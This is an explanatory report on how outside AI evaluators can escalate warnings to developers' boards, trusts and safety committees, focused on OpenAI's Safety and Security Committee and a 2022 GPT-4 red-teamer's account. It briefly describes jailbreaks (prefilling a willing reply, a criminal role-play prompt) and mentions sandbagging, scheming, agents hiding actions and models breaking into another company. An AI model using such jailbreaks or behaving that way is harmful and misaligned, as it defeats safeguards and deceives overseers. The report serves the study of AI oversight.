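# Developers' boards, trusts and safety committees as bodies to which outside AI evaluators can take a warning

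## Who receives an outside evaluator's findings, and who stands above them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and several also let outsiders do so. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, including a government tester, that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims but is not employed by the developer. The evaluator reports its findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. The larger developers have set up bodies above the staff who receive the report to oversee safety: councils of senior staff, committees of the board of directors and, at Anthropic, a trust that elects most of the board. Escalation means taking a concern past the people who first received it to someone with more authority. Whether an outside evaluator can escalate a warning to one of these bodies depends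 largely on contracts that the public seldom sees.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the usual case for outside testing. They argue that developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems, and that a company racing to release a model is badly placed to judge whether the model is safe enough. They mention pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. The employee who receives an outside evaluator's findings works under the same pressure, which is why it matters where the findings go.

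### What outside evaluators do, and who they are

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an organisation applies its own methods to an early version of a model and reaches its own conclusion about some ability, such as planning laboratory work or attacking computer networks. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve, and few outsiders had the equipment to do the same. In expert probing, specialists try a model on scenarios from their own field and score how far it would help a novice. Red-teaming is a separate exercise in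 which testers attack particular safeguards to see whether they break.

Several organisations do this work regularly. METR measures how much a model can accomplish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies deception and manipulation, among other behaviours. Two government bodies also test models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, CAISI tested cyber and biological capabilities, while UK AISI tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI states in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency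 Report* (2025) that both institutes work with it under voluntary agreements from August 2024, so their access depends on the company's consent.

Some outside evaluators are individuals. More than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o before its launch, some of them for months. Such a red-teamer has no institution behind her and little standing if the company ignores her findings. Embedded assessors, at the other extreme, work inside a developer's premises and systems under an agreed scope. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its first four, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

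### The terms of testing

An outside evaluator may get the same interface as a paying customer, the model without its safety filters, or a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, however harmful, so that testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Some evaluators also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can expose sandbagging, where a model detects a test and hides what it can do. Evaluators have little time for this work. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was more than two weeks, one step below the option of more than three. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the result.

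In return, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, which is broad enough to cover the evaluator's findings. The evaluator must keep all of this strictly confidential and submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. The exceptions include disclosures that a law or court requires, but not disclosures that an evaluator makes only because it is alarmed about a model.

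Once the model is public, anyone can test it and publish the results without asking, as OpenAI told the survey, but results from before release still need the company's approval. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, the documents a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It sometimes includes excerpts from an evaluator's report and sometimes its own summary, which it shows to the evaluator first.

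Other arrangements follow a similar pattern. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information could be released, and METR then wrote the public version. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI issued principles for outside assessors in September 2026. Under these principles, labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for confidential material to be removed. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators generally work under custom contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

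Many of these terms are reasonable. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model is dangerous until someone fixes the fault, and testers make errors that a developer can spot. But the terms also mean, perhaps unintentionally, that in the weeks when a warning could still change a launch, the evaluator can take it almost nowhere outside the company.

### One finding, from the tester to the board

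Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model would help someone make biological weapons more than the developer's own tests had suggested. The evaluator first reports this to its point of contact, the developer's employee who arranges its access and receives its results. That person shares the finding with the safety staff who run the developer's own tests and assemble the evidence for a launch decision.

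OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for risks of severe harm, sets out what should happen next at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including any decision to accept the remaining risk, and can act without the SAG's participation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is above Leadership. It oversees safety decisions and can delay or halt releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian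 and EU requirements, adds the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as a further overseer for European purposes.

Outsiders enter this chain mostly at OpenAI's invitation. The SAG "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it, and it weighs any opinion it gets alongside that evidence. Under the newer governance framework, OpenAI also "may solicit" input from outside evaluators. The Preparedness Framework gives employees a channel for complaints that the company is breaking its own rules. Outsiders can report a problem uninvited through a feedback form for model behaviour or the bug bounty programme, both of which lead to staff.

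The chain may also have changed since 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026, after its model Astra came close to the threshold for critical cyber capability. The *Financial Times* had just reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The dispute matters to evaluators because a finding that reaches a team during a reorganisation can easily go no further.

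### Deciding, advising and overseeing

Leadership, the SAG and the SSC hold different kinds of power. Leadership can hold back a model on its own authority. The SAG advises, so if an evaluator persuades it, the SAG can argue the evaluator's case, but even a unanimous SAG can only make recommendations. The SSC oversees. It reviews decisions that others have made or are about to make and steps in if it finds them wrong, so an evaluator who persuades it may get a decision reversed, provided that the SSC learns of the matter in time.

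A body's place in the company matters just as much. A council of staff understands the models and is close to launch decisions, but its members answer to the executives whose plans a warning would disrupt. OpenAI's Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Google DeepMind's two internal review groups, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, also consist of company leaders and staff. Anthropic gives one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the job of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk.

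A board committee has authority over the chief executive, which no staff council has, but it relies on the people it oversees for information. The Preparedness Framework entitles the SSC to "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports, which come from Leadership. A trust is further removed from company decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is separate from the company's shareholders and elects a majority of the board, so it influences the company mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to affect a launch that is days away.

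### Why the route matters

In a hypothetical case, a small testing firm has had access to an unreleased model for two weeks. Three days before launch, the firm's lead tester concludes that the safeguards against biological misuse fail too easily and that the model is unsafe to release. Her contact at the developer disagrees because he thinks that she put more effort into breaking the safeguards than a real attacker would, and that monitoring after launch will catch whatever gets through.

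He may be right, but under ordinary terms his opinion settles the matter unless he chooses to reopen it. She cannot publish, because her results come from an unreleased model. She can ask him to pass her warning up, and a conscientious contact will do so, probably in his own paragraph with his rebuttal attached. Some companies have an emergency procedure, such as the fast track for the SAG that OpenAI's framework includes for severe risks that develop quickly, but an insider has to start it. On Friday she can test the released model like any other customer and publish what she finds, but people will already be using it.

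If her contract allowed it, she could put her case to the board's safety committee on Tuesday. The committee might well hear both sides and agree with her contact, but someone outside the disagreement would have settled it.

The same example shows why a company summary is a poor substitute for a hearing. A director who reads that "external testers identified some weaknesses, which monitoring addresses" has in a sense received the finding, but she does not know that the tester thought the model unsafe, how easily the safeguards failed, or that anyone disputes the claim about monitoring. She can ask only the person who wrote the summary. She most needed to hear about the disagreement, which is the first thing to be left out when one side writes the account. Brundage and colleagues want boards and executives to receive full, unredacted audit reports, even if the public gets a shortened version.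 That would fix the omissions, but it would not let a director question the evaluator or let the evaluator answer the company's rebuttal.

There are good reasons to make an evaluator talk to staff first, but they are weaker reasons for making staff the only route to the directors. Directors cannot read every test result, some outside findings are wrong, and a committee that heard every complaint would soon stop listening. Brundage and colleagues themselves want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit.

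### Reach and action

We can compare bodies as different as a staff council and a trust on two measures. One is reach, which describes how an outside evaluator can bring a warning to the body and takes one of three values.

- **No route:** no known rule, contract or practice brings an outside evaluator's concern to the body.
- **A route only through company staff:** findings arrive if employees forward them, in whatever form the employees choose.
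- **A written right to approach the body:** a contract or policy lets the evaluator go to it without an employee's permission. Transluce has such a right towards the SSC under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

An evaluator who knows a director personally can get a warning just as far as one with a written right to do so, but that access depends on luck and does not help the next evaluator, so it does not count as a written right.

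Action means what the body did with an outsider's finding. It may have been told of the finding, asked questions about it, delayed a release, required a change to a model or its safeguards, or stopped a model. One episode can involve several of these. Being told is the least demanding, and it needs a note of how the body was told, since a summary and a conversation with the evaluator would both count.

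Only the body's own conduct is evidence of how it handles a warning. In the gpt-oss review, outside assessors' advice changed the procedure OpenAI used to estimate the worst case, and the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. This shows that outside scrutiny had an effect, but not that the SSC did anything, because staff can accept a recommendation without a director ever hearing of it. Boards also seldom publish their minutes, so the lack of a record doesn't show that a body ignored a warning. It may never have received the warning, or may have dealt with it in private.

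## The GPT-4 tester who went to an OpenAI director in 2022

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company Waymark uses AI to make video advertisements, tested GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, months before its release in March 2023. By his own account, he took a warning to an OpenAI director, then kept the story to himself for a year. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and a staff revolt brought him back within days. While outsiders were still guessing at the board's reasons, Labenz described his dealings with the director in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, answering the title's question with "I don't think so". He gave a longer account on his podcast. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replayed that account on its own podcast in December 2023 and interviewed him about it.

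Labenz does not name the director or the OpenAI staff he dealt with. His account is the only source for what they said to him and how his place on the programme ended.

### What the testing found

Labenz first got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, as a customer previewing a new product. He thought OpenAI's staff underrated it, asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and soon joined the red team. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, about 80 hours a week, without pay. He estimated that the team had about 30 members, that half of them were active, and that few knew how to get the best out of a language model.

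The first version he tested was helpful-only. When he posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down, the model eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named some, with reasons. Staff assured him that they would not release this version. A later version, labelled "safety", worried him more, because OpenAI expected it to refuse dangerous requests. It refused when he asked bluntly how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered once he had written the first few words of a willing reply for it. Every simple trick of this kind that he tried worked. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce it, and he offered them screenshots.

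Despite these examples, he judged GPT-4 too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, because it made no discoveries of its own, though it matched experts on many routine tasks. He told OpenAI that he supported its release, but he was worried about the next model. OpenAI's models seemed to him to be improving much faster than its means of controlling them, and he thought a successor might be too dangerous to release without better safeguards.

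### From the red team to a director

Labenz first took this to the staff who ran the red team. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and what the company would do if it could not control a later model. They said they had a plan but could not tell him anything about it. He replied that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. As he remembers it, they neither encouraged him to do so nor told him not to.

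Nobody had told him whom to approach. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, and in doing so told them how capable the unreleased model was. They advised him to avoid the press and speak to someone on OpenAI's board, several of whose members had a reputation for taking safety seriously. He got a meeting through these friends.

Labenz expected the director to know at least as much about GPT-4 as he did. The director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, but had never used it, and was "confident" of getting access if needed. Labenz concedes that a year of retelling may have altered his memory of the exact words. He urged the director to try the model and find out whether the company's safeguards were keeping up with the model's capabilities. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

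Another member of the red team, whom Labenz had also consulted, then told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. The staff called him to a video meeting, said it was inappropriate to discuss the model with outsiders, and removed him from the programme. When the director asked the staff about this, they said Labenz was not to be trusted. The director wrote to him that he had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would stay inside the company from then on. Labenz also recalls being assured that the director would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely, but he never learned what the inquiry found or whether the rest of the board heard about it.

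A director heard the evaluator's warning in person and asked staff questions. Labenz's account shows no further action.

The ordinary channel did not work much better for him. During the red-teaming he had submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal tricking someone into revealing personal information, and that even mentioned the prospect of jail. He tried it again on each new version of GPT-4 in 2023 and wrote to OpenAI every time it worked. The company thanked him for the feedback. No version refused the prompt until November 2023, and even then a subtler wording worked. OpenAI may have had a decent reason for not fixing the fault, since freely available models could do the same thing, but it never gave him one.

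### What the board was told about launches

Later statements by former directors make it easier to believe that the director was unfamiliar with GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Labenz's meeting. Helen Toner, who was then on the board, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of the release on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). The Daily Journal reported that she repeated this under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes for The Verge record that Toner was not surprised to have been left out, because she was used to the board knowing little, and that she had concluded Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had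 little confidence in the information it received, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026).

Management may not have thought the ChatGPT launch important enough to take to the board, because the product ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and its success surprised OpenAI itself. That excuse is harder to make for the Deployment Safety Board. This was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, the company's main commercial partner, that reviewed new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which governed the company and did not vet models itself. The joint board's approval was therefore one of the few signs the directors had that somebody had checked a release.

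In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, which found that the test went ahead without the agreed clearance from the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. If that is right, Microsoft was mainly to blame, but OpenAI's directors still needed to know that a partner had tested an unreviewed model on the public. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman did not tell them. The test took place in the same year that OpenAI removed Labenz for describing GPT-4 to a few friends.

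Hagey's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a second lapse. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A similar dispute arose in 2023. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, and that this was untrue. McCauley testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

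Toner and McCauley both voted to dismiss Altman, so they have an interest in showing they had cause. Murati's account is harder to discount because she backed his return. Altman told the court that he felt bad about "misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the briefings. Still, several people in a position to know agree that the directors learned of important releases late, by accident or from inaccurate accounts.

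### Why the approach failed

Labenz reached a director despite having no written procedure to follow. But because no rule told him where to take his concern, he asked friends outside the company, and OpenAI used those conversations as its grounds for removing him. A contract that named a director or a committee would have let him make the same complaint without revealing anything to an outsider, so the director would have had no indiscretion to weigh alongside it.

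The director's reliance on management probably did more harm. Labenz was criticising the red-team programme, and the director asked the people who ran it whether he was right. Most directors would ask staff first about a complaint from a stranger. But the reply, as Labenz reports it, was about his character, which had no bearing on his main claim. Anyone with access to the "safety" version could have tested that claim in a few minutes. A director who had used GPT-4 might have thought of doing so, or of asking a second tester. This director may have done either later, in private.

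OpenAI could also end Labenz's access whenever it liked. Once it had removed him, he could not test later versions, so he could not show that the problem persisted or find out whether OpenAI had fixed it. OpenAI's website also featured his company, Waymark, as a customer, and he says that fear of damaging the relationship was one reason for his long silence. In his essay he urged testing organisations to write protections into their agreements with developers, and suggested that governments stop companies from cutting off red teams that report concerns.

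OpenAI had legitimate reasons to insist on secrecy. Competitors would have paid well to know what GPT-4 could do, and a tester who collects examples of a model planning murders should be careful about whom he tells. Labenz believes the red-teamer who reported him was also concerned about safety, and feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others. Many companies would drop a tester who discussed an unreleased product with friends. But these are reasons to keep findings from outsiders, not from a company's own directors. OpenAI could have disciplined Labenz for talking to his friends and still arranged for the director to hear the rest of his evidence.

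Labenz saw only part of the evidence. The Financial Times (2023) reported that about 50 experts tested GPT-4 over six months, a larger and longer effort than he could see. They included specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Microsoft's researchers were studying the model separately. When ChatGPT came out, Labenz ran his old prompts on it and found its safeguards far better than those he had tested. He also saw OpenAI's choice to launch with a weaker model as a sign of caution. By late 2023 he thought that OpenAI's safety work had always been better than it had looked to him as a tester, though he was not sure it would be enough.

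Other testers disagree about how good the process was. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who was also on the GPT-4 red team, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing needed to go further. Sherwood News interviewed several of OpenAI's red-teamers, and most thought the process was robust. However, it published after the release of o1 in September 2024, when OpenAI had had two years to improve.

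A director who had heard all this in 2022 might reasonably have let GPT-4 go ahead, as Labenz advised. But much of what later reassured Labenz already existed or was under way when he raised his concern, and OpenAI's staff would not tell him about it. He wrote to them afterwards that telling testers so little risked radicalising some of them. They replied that they had learned a lot from the first programme and would do some things differently.

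Both the oversight body and the terms of testing have changed since then. The board's Safety and Security Committee dates to May 2024, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI gave some embedded assessors a written route to the committee.

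## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next major model. Nathan Labenz had taken his warning about GPT-4 to a director in 2022, before the committee existed. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. An evaluator who told the committee that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate would therefore have been complaining partly to the people who ran them. The committee had 90 days to review those safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

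### How the committee gained its powers

In September 2024, after the 90 days were over, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman, Taylor and the employees left, while D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until the company dealt with a safety concern. It had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released that month.

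The announcement said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for major model releases, and that the committee would receive regular technical reports and meet safety and security staff. OpenAI also promised more testing by outside organisations, but made no arrangement for them to brief the committee.

The committee's powers gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who have criticised the restructuring, counted 20 of them.

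Several of these concessions concern the SSC. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board, with a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions.

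Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. However, the agreements made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI's board could previously have withdrawn them by a vote, but doing so now would break commitments to two states.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the committee's powers go, because as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published the contract that contains the approval right, the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, or its definition of a safety and security matter. An evaluator might find, for example, that a new chatbot made vulnerable users dependent on it. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee cares about users' mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but whether it could block a release on mental health grounds depends on the unpublished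 wording.

### The members, and why Paul Christiano joined

The SSC appears to have five members. Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have served since 2024, and all four were still directors of the Foundation in September 2026. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, joined that month. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Nakasone led US Cyber Command, and Seligman was general counsel of Sony. Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher before Christiano joined, so an evaluator with a technical finding now has a better chance of being understood.

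Christiano (2026) gives his reasons for joining the board in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, though he is very unsure whether this will take several months or several years. Better models would then help produce still better ones, and progress could speed up enough to produce superintelligence. Developers also train AI agents to maximise reward, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He believes recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without better ways to align it, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and describes these numbers as rough statements of belief.

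Christiano does not think that OpenAI, or the industry as a whole, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the committee because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because he hopes to offer expertise. He wrote that joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's practices, and that the public should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He also wants developers to share evidence about risks and about how well their safeguards work, which is much of what outside evaluators produce.

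### From a test result to a decision

The committee comes at the end of a process that starts with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers three kinds of ability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model or continues to develop a Critical one.

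Staff first run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. If the scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, the SAG may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, red-teaming by experts or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

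Outsiders therefore tend to enter the process after the company's own tests have raised a doubt. OpenAI promises independent evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It has invited outsiders more freely than this, but the framework does not oblige it to, so an evaluator who could have found something the automated tests missed has no right to see the model.

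If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. Outside evaluators may supply some of the evidence by trying to break the safeguards, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may also consult outside experts on the threat itself, such as biologists who know how hard a particular weapon is to make.

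The SAG then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Its chair has the final say within the group, and under the framework any further demands should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership approves or rejects the SAG's recommendation. Leadership can also act without one, so the SAG cannot block a release by delaying its advice.

The SSC oversees these decisions, but the framework gives the full board the power to reverse them. OpenAI wrote the framework before its agreements with the attorneys general, which let the committee itself demand changes or stop a release.

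An outside finding may go through a staff report, a SAG recommendation, a leadership decision and a briefing, all internal to OpenAI, before it reaches the SSC. The evaluator cannot easily check what happened to it during those steps. OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, but it does not offer outsiders that summary.

### A second framework, and a rewrite

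OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks. The new framework applies to smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, which the older framework does not treat as separate categories.

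For an outside evaluator, the two documents are fairly similar. Section 5 of OpenAI's new framework lists much the same kinds of outside help, all of them optional. Section 6 makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another in the EU. It refers the reader to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. Neither section gives an evaluator a way to reach the SSC, whose only explicit role in the framework is to oversee material changes to it.

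Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one, partly because the old one commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators and the new one only permits it. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the old commitment depends on what OpenAI thinks a release warrants. The group's argument about enforcement is stronger. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their published frameworks, which for OpenAI means the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's other promises about outside testing are voluntary.

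The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI committed to reviewing it at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached Critical, because it had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI had begun a rewrite by August 2026 but had not finished it by 1 September, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI therefore had to decide on Astra's safeguards without the standards it had expected the framework to contain by then.

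At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before continuing major training runs, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. These reviews may already have changed the process that the 2025 document describes. The Frontier Governance Framework seems to have changed less. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks edits to web pages, found only one change to the framework's page in August, a new link to a news article.

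### Can an evaluator use the staff complaints channel?

The complaints channel in the Preparedness Framework is for employees, but OpenAI's general complaints policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is broader. It applies to employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". This plainly includes contractors, and probably an evaluator whom OpenAI pays to test a model, and perhaps a volunteer like Labenz. It is harder to see how it could include a government institute or a research group that tests models for its own purposes, since neither provides services to OpenAI. OpenAI could settle the matter by naming outside evaluators in the policy.

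An evaluator who qualifies can report that a model is unsafe, that its safeguards are too weak or that there are gaps in the red-teaming. The report goes to OpenAI's compliance team, anonymously if the evaluator prefers. Compliance staff discuss it with experts in the company and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC "as appropriate". They notify the evaluator when the review is over. This route to the SSC goes through company staff but bypasses the evaluator's own point of contact, which would have suited Labenz, whose complaint was about the team that managed him.

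The policy prohibits retaliation and lets everyone it covers report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. One example it gives is the California attorney general, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. This freedom to report externally could be more useful than the internal channel to an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement. In the EU, the policy also protects contractors, subcontractors and suppliers wherever whistleblower law requires it.

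Outside evaluators who want to pass a warning through OpenAI's staff depend on employees feeling free to work with them. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outside organisations in ways their jobs did not allow. They wrote that OpenAI was still making up its rules for the inquiry as it went along, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

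The letter is one side of a dispute over dismissals, and OpenAI may have had reasons that the three do not mention or do not accept. Their request makes sense whoever was right about the dismissals, because a point of contact who is unsure what he may discuss with an evaluator will probably say less and may hesitate to argue the evaluator's case to his superiors. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November the company named METR as one of its first embedded assessors.

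### The delays

Kolter told O'Brien in a November 2025 interview that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever delayed or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, live coverage for The Verge). In the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that on many other occasions the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He said the company had not resisted.

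Kolter sits on the board of the organisation Musk was suing, and evidence of active oversight helped its defence. But he was testifying in court, where a false claim would have been risky, and there is no obvious reason to doubt him. His answer shows that the SSC does more than receive briefings and that it reviews at least some models before release. A warning that reached the committee during such a review would arrive in time to affect the release.

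Kolter did not name the models or give the committee's reasons, and nothing on the public record connects any of the delays to an outside finding. An outside evaluator may well have prompted one of them, since briefings on a major release could include outside tests, but the committee may equally have thought OpenAI's own evidence was insufficient. Until OpenAI explains the delays, they are evidence that the SSC will slow a release, but not that it has done so because of an outside finding.

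Kolter described the committee as making requests, and by his account the company complied each time, so the public has not seen what happens when a chief executive refuses. The agreements with the attorneys general should let the committee prevail in that case, but its members would need enough confidence in their evidence to overrule the people who know the model best.

OpenAI has explained in more detail a slowdown that came after Kolter's testimony and is separate from his two delays. In August 2026, it slowed the development of Astra and put off any release until it had better safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did so because its internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI presented the slowdown as required by its own framework and did not cite an outside warning.

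Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC has used its powers. It suggested including this in the company's first annual report on its mission, which the agreements require and was due in autumn 2026. If the report gave even a general reason for each delay and noted whether outside testing had contributed, evaluators could judge much better whether the committee listens to findings like theirs.

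### Time, staff and independence

The same group found the two delays encouraging but doubts that the SSC can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly to give out grants, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

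The committee's five directors have little or no staff of their own, which is a serious weakness if they have to judge an outsider's warning. A finding about a new model can involve hundreds of pages of test records, and the company's rebuttal can be just as long. Someone has to read both, work out where they disagree and perhaps ask for another test, all in the few days before a launch. The directors will find it difficult to do that more than occasionally.

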